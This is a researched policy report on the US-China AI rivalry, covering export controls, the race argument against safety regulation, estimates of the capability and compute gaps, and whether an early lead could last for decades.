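# The US lead over China in AI: whether today's policy choices could last for decades, and how the race argument enters debates on regulation

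## The policy choices and the argument about China

Many American officials and technology companies believe that the AI policies the United States adopts now will decide whether it stays ahead of China for decades. The disputes are mainly over limits on the computing hardware China may buy and safety rules for American developers. People who share this worry about China often disagree sharply about the safety rules.

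Versions of the claim cover very different time spans. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, concludes that policymakers' decisions this year "will determine the future of transformative AI". Yet Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and its scenarios stop at 2028. Williams (2025) describes a US-China competition "spanning decades", with the balance of power at stake. The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) goes furthest in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quoting Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, on the danger of "losing a lead that is never recoverable".

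The Trump administration also holds a version of the claim. It titled its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a critical article, the plan assumes that whichever country dominates the technology will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as part of the American race narrative. Members of both parties want to keep the lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026), a report on a June 2026 congressional hearing.

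### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago is usually ordinary today. The capability lead is how far the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually given in months.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Running models matters as much as training them, because a country short of chips may build a good model but be unable to serve it to many users. Anthropic adds that researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms.

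Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, and companies must apply for a licence to ship them to restricted buyers. The controls cover sales of chips but not remote access to them, so, as Anthropic complains, Chinese companies can train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

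Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute with China is about distillation without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts on American services and collecting the answers as training data.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese labs have released many of their strong models this way, though Anthropic thinks they have begun to keep the best ones to themselves.

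Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but some states have passed their own laws. A preemption bill can therefore amount to deregulation if it removes the state rules without replacing them.

### From China's 2017 plan to the end of 2024

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan's stated purposes, quoted here from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), include building China's "first-mover advantage" in AI. The plan called for Chinese AI to be in step with the advanced countries by 2020. By 2025, some Chinese technologies were to lead the world, and the core AI industry was to be worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth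 more than 1 trillion yuan.

American writers on the rivalry often cite the plan's 2030 goal, but its passages on China's weaknesses and the risks of AI get less attention. The State Council admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also told officials to minimise the risks of AI and keep its development "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it wanted China to have its first AI laws and the ability to assess AI security by 2025.

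Washington's most prominent early answer came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that reported to Congress and the White House. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The commissioners approved their 750-page report in March 2021, after two years of work. The *Final Report* warned that America's technological predominance was under threat "for the first time since World War II" and that China could become the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". Schmidt told Axios that the United States had to invest in key technologies and fully integrate AI into the military.

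On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration moved to hold China back directly by issuing two rules, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules restricted China's access to high-performance chips, computers containing them, and parts for supercomputers. They also aimed to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. Sellers needed a licence to supply any Chinese factory working above certain technical thresholds, such as one making advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. If the factory had a Chinese owner, the application faced a "presumption of denial". American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such a factory with its production.

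The Bureau officially justified the new rules by arguing that China used these items to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had spoken of the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, a view that made the size of the gap itself a goal of policy. *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, records that the Bureau tied the rules to that phrase when it briefed the public.

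In the last event of the period, Congress received the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 19 November 2024. The commission is an official advisory body that studies how trade with China affects national security. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains".

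In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, thought it critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI. He expected the government to achieve this through contracts with AI companies, with the details left to the executive branch.

These American documents mostly recommended funding, military adoption of AI and denying hardware to China. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, had already begun to cite China as a reason for a separate remedy, which was to keep rules on American developers light.

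### The race argument in six premises

The race argument is that the United States should avoid rules that slow its AI developers because it must stay ahead of China in AI. The argument depends on six premises. People who make it rarely state all six, and few defend them all at once.

1. The United States has a lead small enough to lose. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could cost the country that margin, as Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported. Dan Wang gives the same range in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

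2. Keeping the lead now brings advantages that last for decades. Brose's reason is that better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind improves more slowly and can never catch up. Thiessen contrasts this with the Cold War, when the United States could close a gap in missiles by producing more of them. A different reason appears in Trump's action plan, which American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes: the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". That would be an advantage of markets and habits, and it could arise even if AI never improved itself at all.

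3. Policy can change the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, named access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, looks at the American side instead. In his view, keeping the lead takes strong relationships between policymakers and the leading labs, and regulation that supports innovation.

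4. China is racing and will not hold back. Without this premise there is an obvious alternative, which is for both countries to slow down together. Thiessen's column carries the warning that a freeze on AI development "would just hand the advantage to Beijing". Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that the Chinese government has put into AI and semiconductors.

5. Safety rules slow US developers enough to matter. The Wilson Center's *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race* warns that overly restrictive regulation could let China take the lead. The congressman Brian Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*, thinks the race depends on "smart policy, not government control". How much delay is "enough" depends on the size of the lead. If it is eight months, a rule that costs developers two weeks is a very different thing from one that costs them half a year.

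6. Losing the lead would do more harm than weaker safeguards. Thiessen states this one openly: for him the "real AI threat to humanity" is that Americans panic, brake and lose to China. Anthropic, which does not draw his conclusion about regulation, describes what he and others fear. Authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers, and powerful AI might let them do without. On the other side of the scale are the harms that safeguards exist to prevent. The worst of these, for Rendall and colleagues, is that people lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are.

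The conclusion is that the United States should keep its rules on AI developers light.

The argument depends on all six. If the American lead were five years, a rule that delayed developers by a month would not threaten it. If the rules caused almost no delay, the country could have both the lead and the safeguards. Someone who thinks the rules do slow developers can still support them, if the accidents or misuse they prevent would be worse than a smaller lead.

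The word "light" is also vague. The Wilson Center piece warns against overly restrictive rules and, in the same passage, calls for "balanced regulations" against algorithmic bias and misinformation. People who accept every premise above could still vote differently on a particular bill.

### What the case for export controls leaves out

The argument for export controls requires only the first four premises. If the lead is small but worth a great deal, policy can change it, and China will not slow down by itself, then the United States has a reason to restrict what China can buy. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether safety testing delays American companies, or on whether losing the lead would be worse than weakening safeguards. However, the third premise must hold for chips in particular, so that restricting them slows Chinese developers.

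The two policies affect the lead separately, because the lead depends on how fast each country's developers progress, and export controls affect the Chinese developers while safety rules affect the American ones. If, hypothetically, the lead were eight months, a new testing rule set American developers back by one month, and tighter chip controls set Chinese developers back by three, the lead would grow to ten months even with the testing rule in force.

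Anthropic holds this combination of views. In its paper on 2028, it asks the government to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and deter distillation. On its policy page, it lists that paper next to its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for how governments should address catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. The company wants binding audits of frontier models, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, The Decoder's account of what Anthropic published alongside an essay by its chief executive.

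Anthropic also argues that the two policies might help each other. If Chinese labs were level with American ones or just behind, it says, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind. A wide lead would give them room to be careful. This is close to the reverse of the race argument, because it treats the rivalry with China as a reason to protect the lead and so make safeguards easier to adopt.

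Others accept the rivalry without concluding that rules should be light. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) holds that the United States can slow down and keep its lead, provided that Washington makes a serious effort to secure the same restraint from Beijing. This leaves the fourth premise open, since American policy might change whether it holds. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts the second premise and asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models is supposed to turn into military domination.

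Concern about heavy regulation can also go with low expectations of export controls, as it does in the Wilson Center piece. The piece argues that sanctions on technology "have limits", citing the Chinese company Huawei, which took smartphone sales from Apple with a new chip despite years of American restrictions. Export controls are also in some tension with the general case for leaving American companies alone, because the October 2022 rules are regulations that American chip and equipment makers, among others, must obey.

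## What the US lead consists of and how large it is

David Sacks put the US lead over China in model capability at six to nine months. A country can also lead in compute, in how widely its own firms use AI, in how many people abroad rely on its systems, and in how its armed forces use them. The United States leads in model capability and compute, but the evidence on the other three does not settle which country is ahead.

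Two lists try to set out what the countries are competing for. Colin Kahl is a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre works at the research organisation RAND. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races:

1. to innovate, which for them means reaching AGI
2. to bring AI into national security organisations
3. to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption
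4. to shape the AI technology that the rest of the world uses
5. the race to the bottom, in which competitors each cut safeguards because they expect the others to do so

They want both countries to stay out of the last one. They think the United States has a narrow lead at best in innovation and is in a far more precarious position in the other four.

Anthropic lists four fronts: intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience, by which it means staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. The first three correspond to races on Kahl and Mitre's list, except that Anthropic counts the state's use of AI, including by its security forces, under domestic adoption. A larger difference is that Anthropic ranks intelligence as the most important front, while Kahl and Mitre suspect that reaching the frontier first may not be decisive and that whoever uses the technology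 best will win. Neither list includes compute as a separate contest. Anthropic regards it as an input to every front, and it is also where the gap between the two countries is widest.

### Model capability

Researchers can only estimate indirectly how many months one model is behind another. They give both models the same tests, put the results on a common scale, and work out how long the leading country's models took to improve by the difference in scores.

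The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Dividing a gap in points by this monthly rate converts it to months.

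The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6 at 151.60 and GPT-5.5 at 158.22.

- Gap in points: 158.22 − 151.60 = 6.62
- Gap in months: 6.62 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 5.7

The size of the lead depends on the method used to measure it. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models in jumps, so there is seldom an American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one. An analyst can count from the nearest American model above it, from the nearest one below, or, as in the calculation above, from a smooth line through all the American models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored a little higher than Kimi K2.6, came out five months before it, while GPT-5, which scored a little lower, came out more than eight months before it. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's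 range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, a spread equal to about nine months of progress at the usual rate.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, uses a scoring method from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. CAISI fits these values to the test results and scales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

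News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the figure at about 3% by October.

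These percentages are consistent with a lag of several months. Kimi K2.6 was only 4.2% below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's scale, a gap equal to nearly six months of progress. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 11%, but the lag in months would not change.

Some estimates rest on judgement or on less detailed evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates a lag of 3 to 12 months in its report *Red Lines* (2026), which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated how far open-weight models trail, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi makes a guess about that model, which Moonshot released in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*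 (2026) tested another Chinese model, which Z.ai released in June.

| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models with the US frontier | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed ones | 4 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | Top model of each country | 2.7% |
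| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models | About 8 months |
| David Sacks, in Moriarty | June 2026 | The two countries, no method given | 6 to 9 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | About 6 months |
| thezvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with closed US models | At least 4 months, best guess 6 |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | 2026 | Open-weight models with the frontier | 4 to 7 months |
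| CNAS, in 虎嗅网 | 2026 | Chinese models with US models | 3 to 12 months |

Sacks's range fits CAISI's result for DeepSeek and Epoch's average up to 2025, but it is at the high end of the estimates for the summer of 2026. In 2025 he estimated a shorter lead, with China "maybe" three to six months behind, according to Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. He published no method with either estimate, so it is unclear whether the lead grew or he changed his mind.

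Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag in 2026 looks low given its own scores. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. Epoch compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A lag of five to eight months is a fair reading of the whole table.

It is harder to say whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI's earlier range, for the start of 2025, was six to ten months, so by that measure China has gained. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A month of lag also means more than it used to. thezvi remarks that the months are "denser now", and Epoch's figures support this. Six months of progress is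 7 points at the current rate, compared with 3 points at the rate for non-reasoning models.

### Unreleased models and inflated scores

Most of these estimates compare models that anyone can buy or download, but the leading American labs have stronger models that they have not released publicly. One is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026 and which CAISI tested. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in building a working attack on part of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. On PortBench, which measures how well models rewrite programs in another programming language, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Comparing public models can therefore understate the American lead a great deal in one skill and hardly at all in another.

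People outside the labs cannot measure models that only the labs have tested, and Chinese labs may be holding models back as well. How much the hidden part of the lead matters depends on its use, since a lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research but not to win customers abroad.

Developers in either country can also train for benchmarks. If test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data, a model's score rises without the model becoming more useful. Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing any results, included two that were not public, and found a lag of eight months. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On PortBench, one of the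 non-public tests, it scored only 44%, against GPT-5.5's 78%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The Chinese model Kimi K3 caused the most excitement. It topped a public leaderboard for web-page coding (Ji and Pedone, *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*) and ranked third in the world for "model intelligence" in July (Associated Press, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) then tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never gained full control of the target, which the strongest models did on about 20. These preliminary tests measured only hacking, so they don't prove that its coding scores were inflated.

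The choice of tests can also exaggerate the lead. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, including cybersecurity and software engineering, where DeepSeek's model was far behind GPT-5.5. In science and mathematics, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. Giving more weight to those two fields would make the measured American lead smaller.

### Compute

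In its paper on 2028, Anthropic wrote that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much aggregate computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the processing performance of each chip, taken mainly from the companies' roadmaps.

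The 4% is McGuire's high estimate for Huawei in 2026, though at one point he gives it as about 5%. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips that year, half of them its existing Ascend 910C and half the new Ascend 950. It also assumes that Nvidia raises its output from 4.5 million chips to 6.75 million, and that each new Nvidia design accounts for 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. In his middle scenario, Huawei makes one million chips, which comes to less than 3% of Nvidia's output. Anthropic did not mention that it was quoting the high estimate, though the middle one would have helped its case more.

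Epoch AI later reached almost the same percentage with a different method. It estimated that Huawei could get enough memory, the part in shortest supply, for 1.5 million chips in 2026. Because the chips differ so much in computing power, Epoch converted them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| | Chips made in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
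| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million |

That puts Huawei's output at 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range. About a third of Huawei's chips in this estimate depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Both analyses count rated performance. Huawei's chips probably do worse in use because its software is less mature. More importantly, the analyses compare two companies, not two countries. They omit the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, those of other Chinese chipmakers, and the American chips that Chinese firms buy, rent or smuggle. Imports could quickly add to China's computing power. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire calculated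 that three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightens its restrictions.

Even an 11 to 1 advantage is far larger than a lead of a few months in model quality would suggest. Anthropic attributes this mismatch to Chinese labs' talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation.

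### Adoption at home

China is ahead in industrial robots. It installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations. China has roughly two million in operation.

Robot installations are an imperfect measure of AI adoption because many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement without using AI, and a country with more factories will buy more robots anyway. Froman cites some more direct evidence. Nearly half of the new manufacturing equipment sold in China in 2024 had features such as machine vision or autonomous control. China's industry ministry also expected more than 60% of large manufacturers to have adopted "some form" of AI in production by the end of 2025, though a company could meet that standard with very little AI.

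Kahl and Mitre think that US companies excel in software but have fallen behind in physical industries. The AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global, but investment in AI companies does not measure how much other companies use their products. The robot figures show that China leads in industrial automation, but not that it leads in adoption as a whole, because no good count covers factories and offices in both countries on the same terms.

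### Use abroad

Chinese models are spreading largely because they are cheap and open. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, some Chinese models cost as little as a seventeenth as much as comparable American ones, according to 虎嗅网's translation of the CNAS report. CNAS thinks these models have attracted many users and are creating a lasting dependence on them. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, likewise found Chinese open-weight models far cheaper to use and only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

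List prices exaggerate the saving, because a model that needs more words to reach an answer costs more per task. CAISI compared the full cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, counters that businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models. Both accounts may be right if small developers choose by price and large firms by quality. Worldwide use is hard to measure because people who download a model and run it on their own machines do not have to report it.

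The American advantage is clearer in data centres. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. But Kahl and Mitre warn that American companies concentrate on wealthy countries, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America open to subsidised Chinese systems that are "good enough".

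### Military use

No public measure exists for comparing how well the US and Chinese militaries use AI. CNAS judges that the leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and help plan operations, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept the Chinese military from deploying them widely. Anthropic says the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks.

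Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage because it requires its civilian companies to work with its military, while American security agencies buy technology slowly and do not get early access to the newest models. If Kahl and Mitre are right, a Chinese model that is six months behind could still reach soldiers before a better American one. The tests of Kimi K3 show an American lead in hacking ability, but they did not measure what either military can do with the models.

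### Which leads the United States holds

The United States leads China by a wide margin in compute and in data centres abroad. It also leads in model capability, probably by five to eight months for public models and by more in some skills if unreleased models are counted. China leads in industrial robots and probably in the use of AI in manufacturing. It is uncertain which country leads in adoption across the whole economy, in the use of its models abroad, or in military use.

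Safety rules for frontier developers would bear most directly on model capability, where the American lead is real but short.

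## Whether an early lead can last for decades

A lead of five to eight months in model capability would not normally matter to anyone planning for 2050. People who think it does have to explain what would keep the lead in place. One possibility is lock-in, which means that an early advantage has become difficult or impossible for others to undo. A country could also stay ahead for decades without lock-in by doing better than its rivals every year, but then this year's policy would matter no more than any other year's.

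Anyone who says the window for securing a lasting lead is closing is claiming both that acting now would have lasting effects and that the same action a few years later would not.

### Why a lead might last

One reason an early lead might last is that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. Anthropic concludes that a country with more compute will also pull ahead in algorithms, and that its lead in AI will then last.

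In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Labs cannot run all their research in parallel, so 3.5 times the compute might give only 1.9 times the research speed (roughly the square root of 3.5). Even so, the American lab would do almost two years of its rival's research every year.

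So far the lead has not grown like that. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the United States already had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, but had not gained a lasting lead in capability from it. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025 and trail by about as much now. Either compute speeds up progress less than Parrack estimates, or American advances reach China almost as fast as American labs make them.

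Another possible reason, which Brose gives, is that better AI helps to build better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes this reasoning without endorsing it. According to this reasoning, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers' skill no longer limits progress, and the gap between the leader and everyone else widens faster each year. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress suddenly accelerates.

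In an old pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That has not happened yet, as several Chinese labs are still within a year of the frontier.

There is better evidence that the acceleration has begun. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But acceleration doesn't have to favour the leader, because a Chinese lab whose AI systems are six months behind will also speed up by using them for research. The gap will widen only if the leader gains more from having slightly better systems than it loses through copying.

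Customers and standards might also settle on one country's systems. A company that has built its software around one supplier's models, chips and cloud service has to pay to switch. Abiri lists these switching costs among the usual reasons for expecting a lead to last, along with the billions of dollars needed for a frontier data centre. The same reasoning can be used against export controls. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a camp that wants to "flood the zone" with American technology until it becomes the global standard, and that fears strict controls will create competitors. Anthropic tries to combine the two approaches by keeping advanced chips from China while promoting American AI everywhere else.

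Finally, a country might turn a brief lead into lasting military or economic power. Amadori and colleagues use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority great enough to dominate every other country. Proposed routes to it include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that can stop a nuclear strike, and huge swarms of drones. The winner could then stop all rival AI programmes by threat or force, so its dominance would no longer depend on how long its technical lead lasted.

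Rendall and colleagues report two objections. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Bauschard adds that drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as good software.

A rival might also act before the leader could turn its early lead into a lasting advantage. Bauschard points out that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its own time to act was running out, and cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became durable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear-armed state would go to war over a seemingly harmless research programme, but they don't rule it out if the programme were making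 visibly runaway progress.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper of 14 May 2026 combines most of these mechanisms. It starts from a forecast that transformative AI, which the company calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", will probably arrive by 2028. In Anthropic's view, China cannot make enough advanced chips, so to stay close its labs depend on smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and on distilling American models. They also use those models to speed up their own research.

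To show the scale of the smuggling, Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If Washington and its allies close both workarounds, the company says, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It calls 2026 the likely "breakaway opportunity", because compute is growing quickly and AI is starting to do AI research.

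In the first scenario, governments act, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American lab releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI and fix weaknesses in their computer networks. The lead also reinforces itself, because it attracts allies, customers and scientists, and gives the United States leverage to get China to cooperate on AI governance.

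In the second scenario, governments leave the loopholes open or relax the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Beijing gets its companies and armed forces to adopt AI faster than the United States does, and China's military hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheap models on older chips. China can spare those chips for export because it uses American ones at home.

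China is roughly a few months behind the US in AI today. The bad scenario is therefore mostly today's gap lasting until AI is much more powerful, and its harm depends at least as much on the forecast that AI will become transformative as on any Chinese catch-up.

The paper also gives less support to the idea of a lead lasting decades than its wording suggests. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". If smuggling and distillation can erode a lead before 2028, they can also do so afterwards, so the United States would have to keep up its enforcement. "Lock in" here means something closer to "secure for now", unless the feedback from AI research is strong enough to sustain the lead without that enforcement.

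Anthropic has a commercial interest in what it recommends. A crackdown on distillation would protect the closed models it sells, tighter chip controls would hold back competitors, and a campaign to export American AI would bring it customers. It also gives up some revenue for its position. According to Chhabra, it has refused since September 2025 to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, anywhere in the world. The argument may still be right, but the claims that help Anthropic most, such as how much Chinese progress comes from distillation, need independent evidence.

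Anthropic's emphasis has shifted since May. In a September essay, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and argued that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Bauschard summarizes the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wanted to maintain export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety. On this view, the lead is useful partly because it gives the United States time to work on safety. A country that uses up its lead would still have to regain it, which Parrack thinks the American advantage in compute would make possible.

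### Published criticism of the paper

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote the most detailed reply. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he questioned seven of the paper's assumptions.

Ding mainly disputes the timetable. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding has heard that such AI is two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. The timetable matters for export controls, which may push China to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains that later controls cannot reach. If AI changes the balance of power within two years, that industry will come too late to matter much. But if AI takes ten years or more, the United States will have to deal with that industry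 and will have gained much less from the controls.

Ding also disputes Anthropic's claim that a military can deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". The claim came from a discussion of weapons development during the war in Ukraine, and he thinks there is good evidence that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. He also doubts that the world must choose between an all-American and an all-Chinese AI system. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and it used to offer a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove the censorship. Customers who can switch models this easily are not locked in to either country's, though a company would find it harder to replace its chips or cloud provider.

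One reader commented under Ding's post that Ding had not taken seriously the chance of very fast progress. The objection has some merit. Ding's post has only one paragraph on AI that improves AI, and a few months later Amodei reported that this was driving a sharp acceleration. His report does not prove that a lead will last, but it weakens the assumption that large effects will take ten years.

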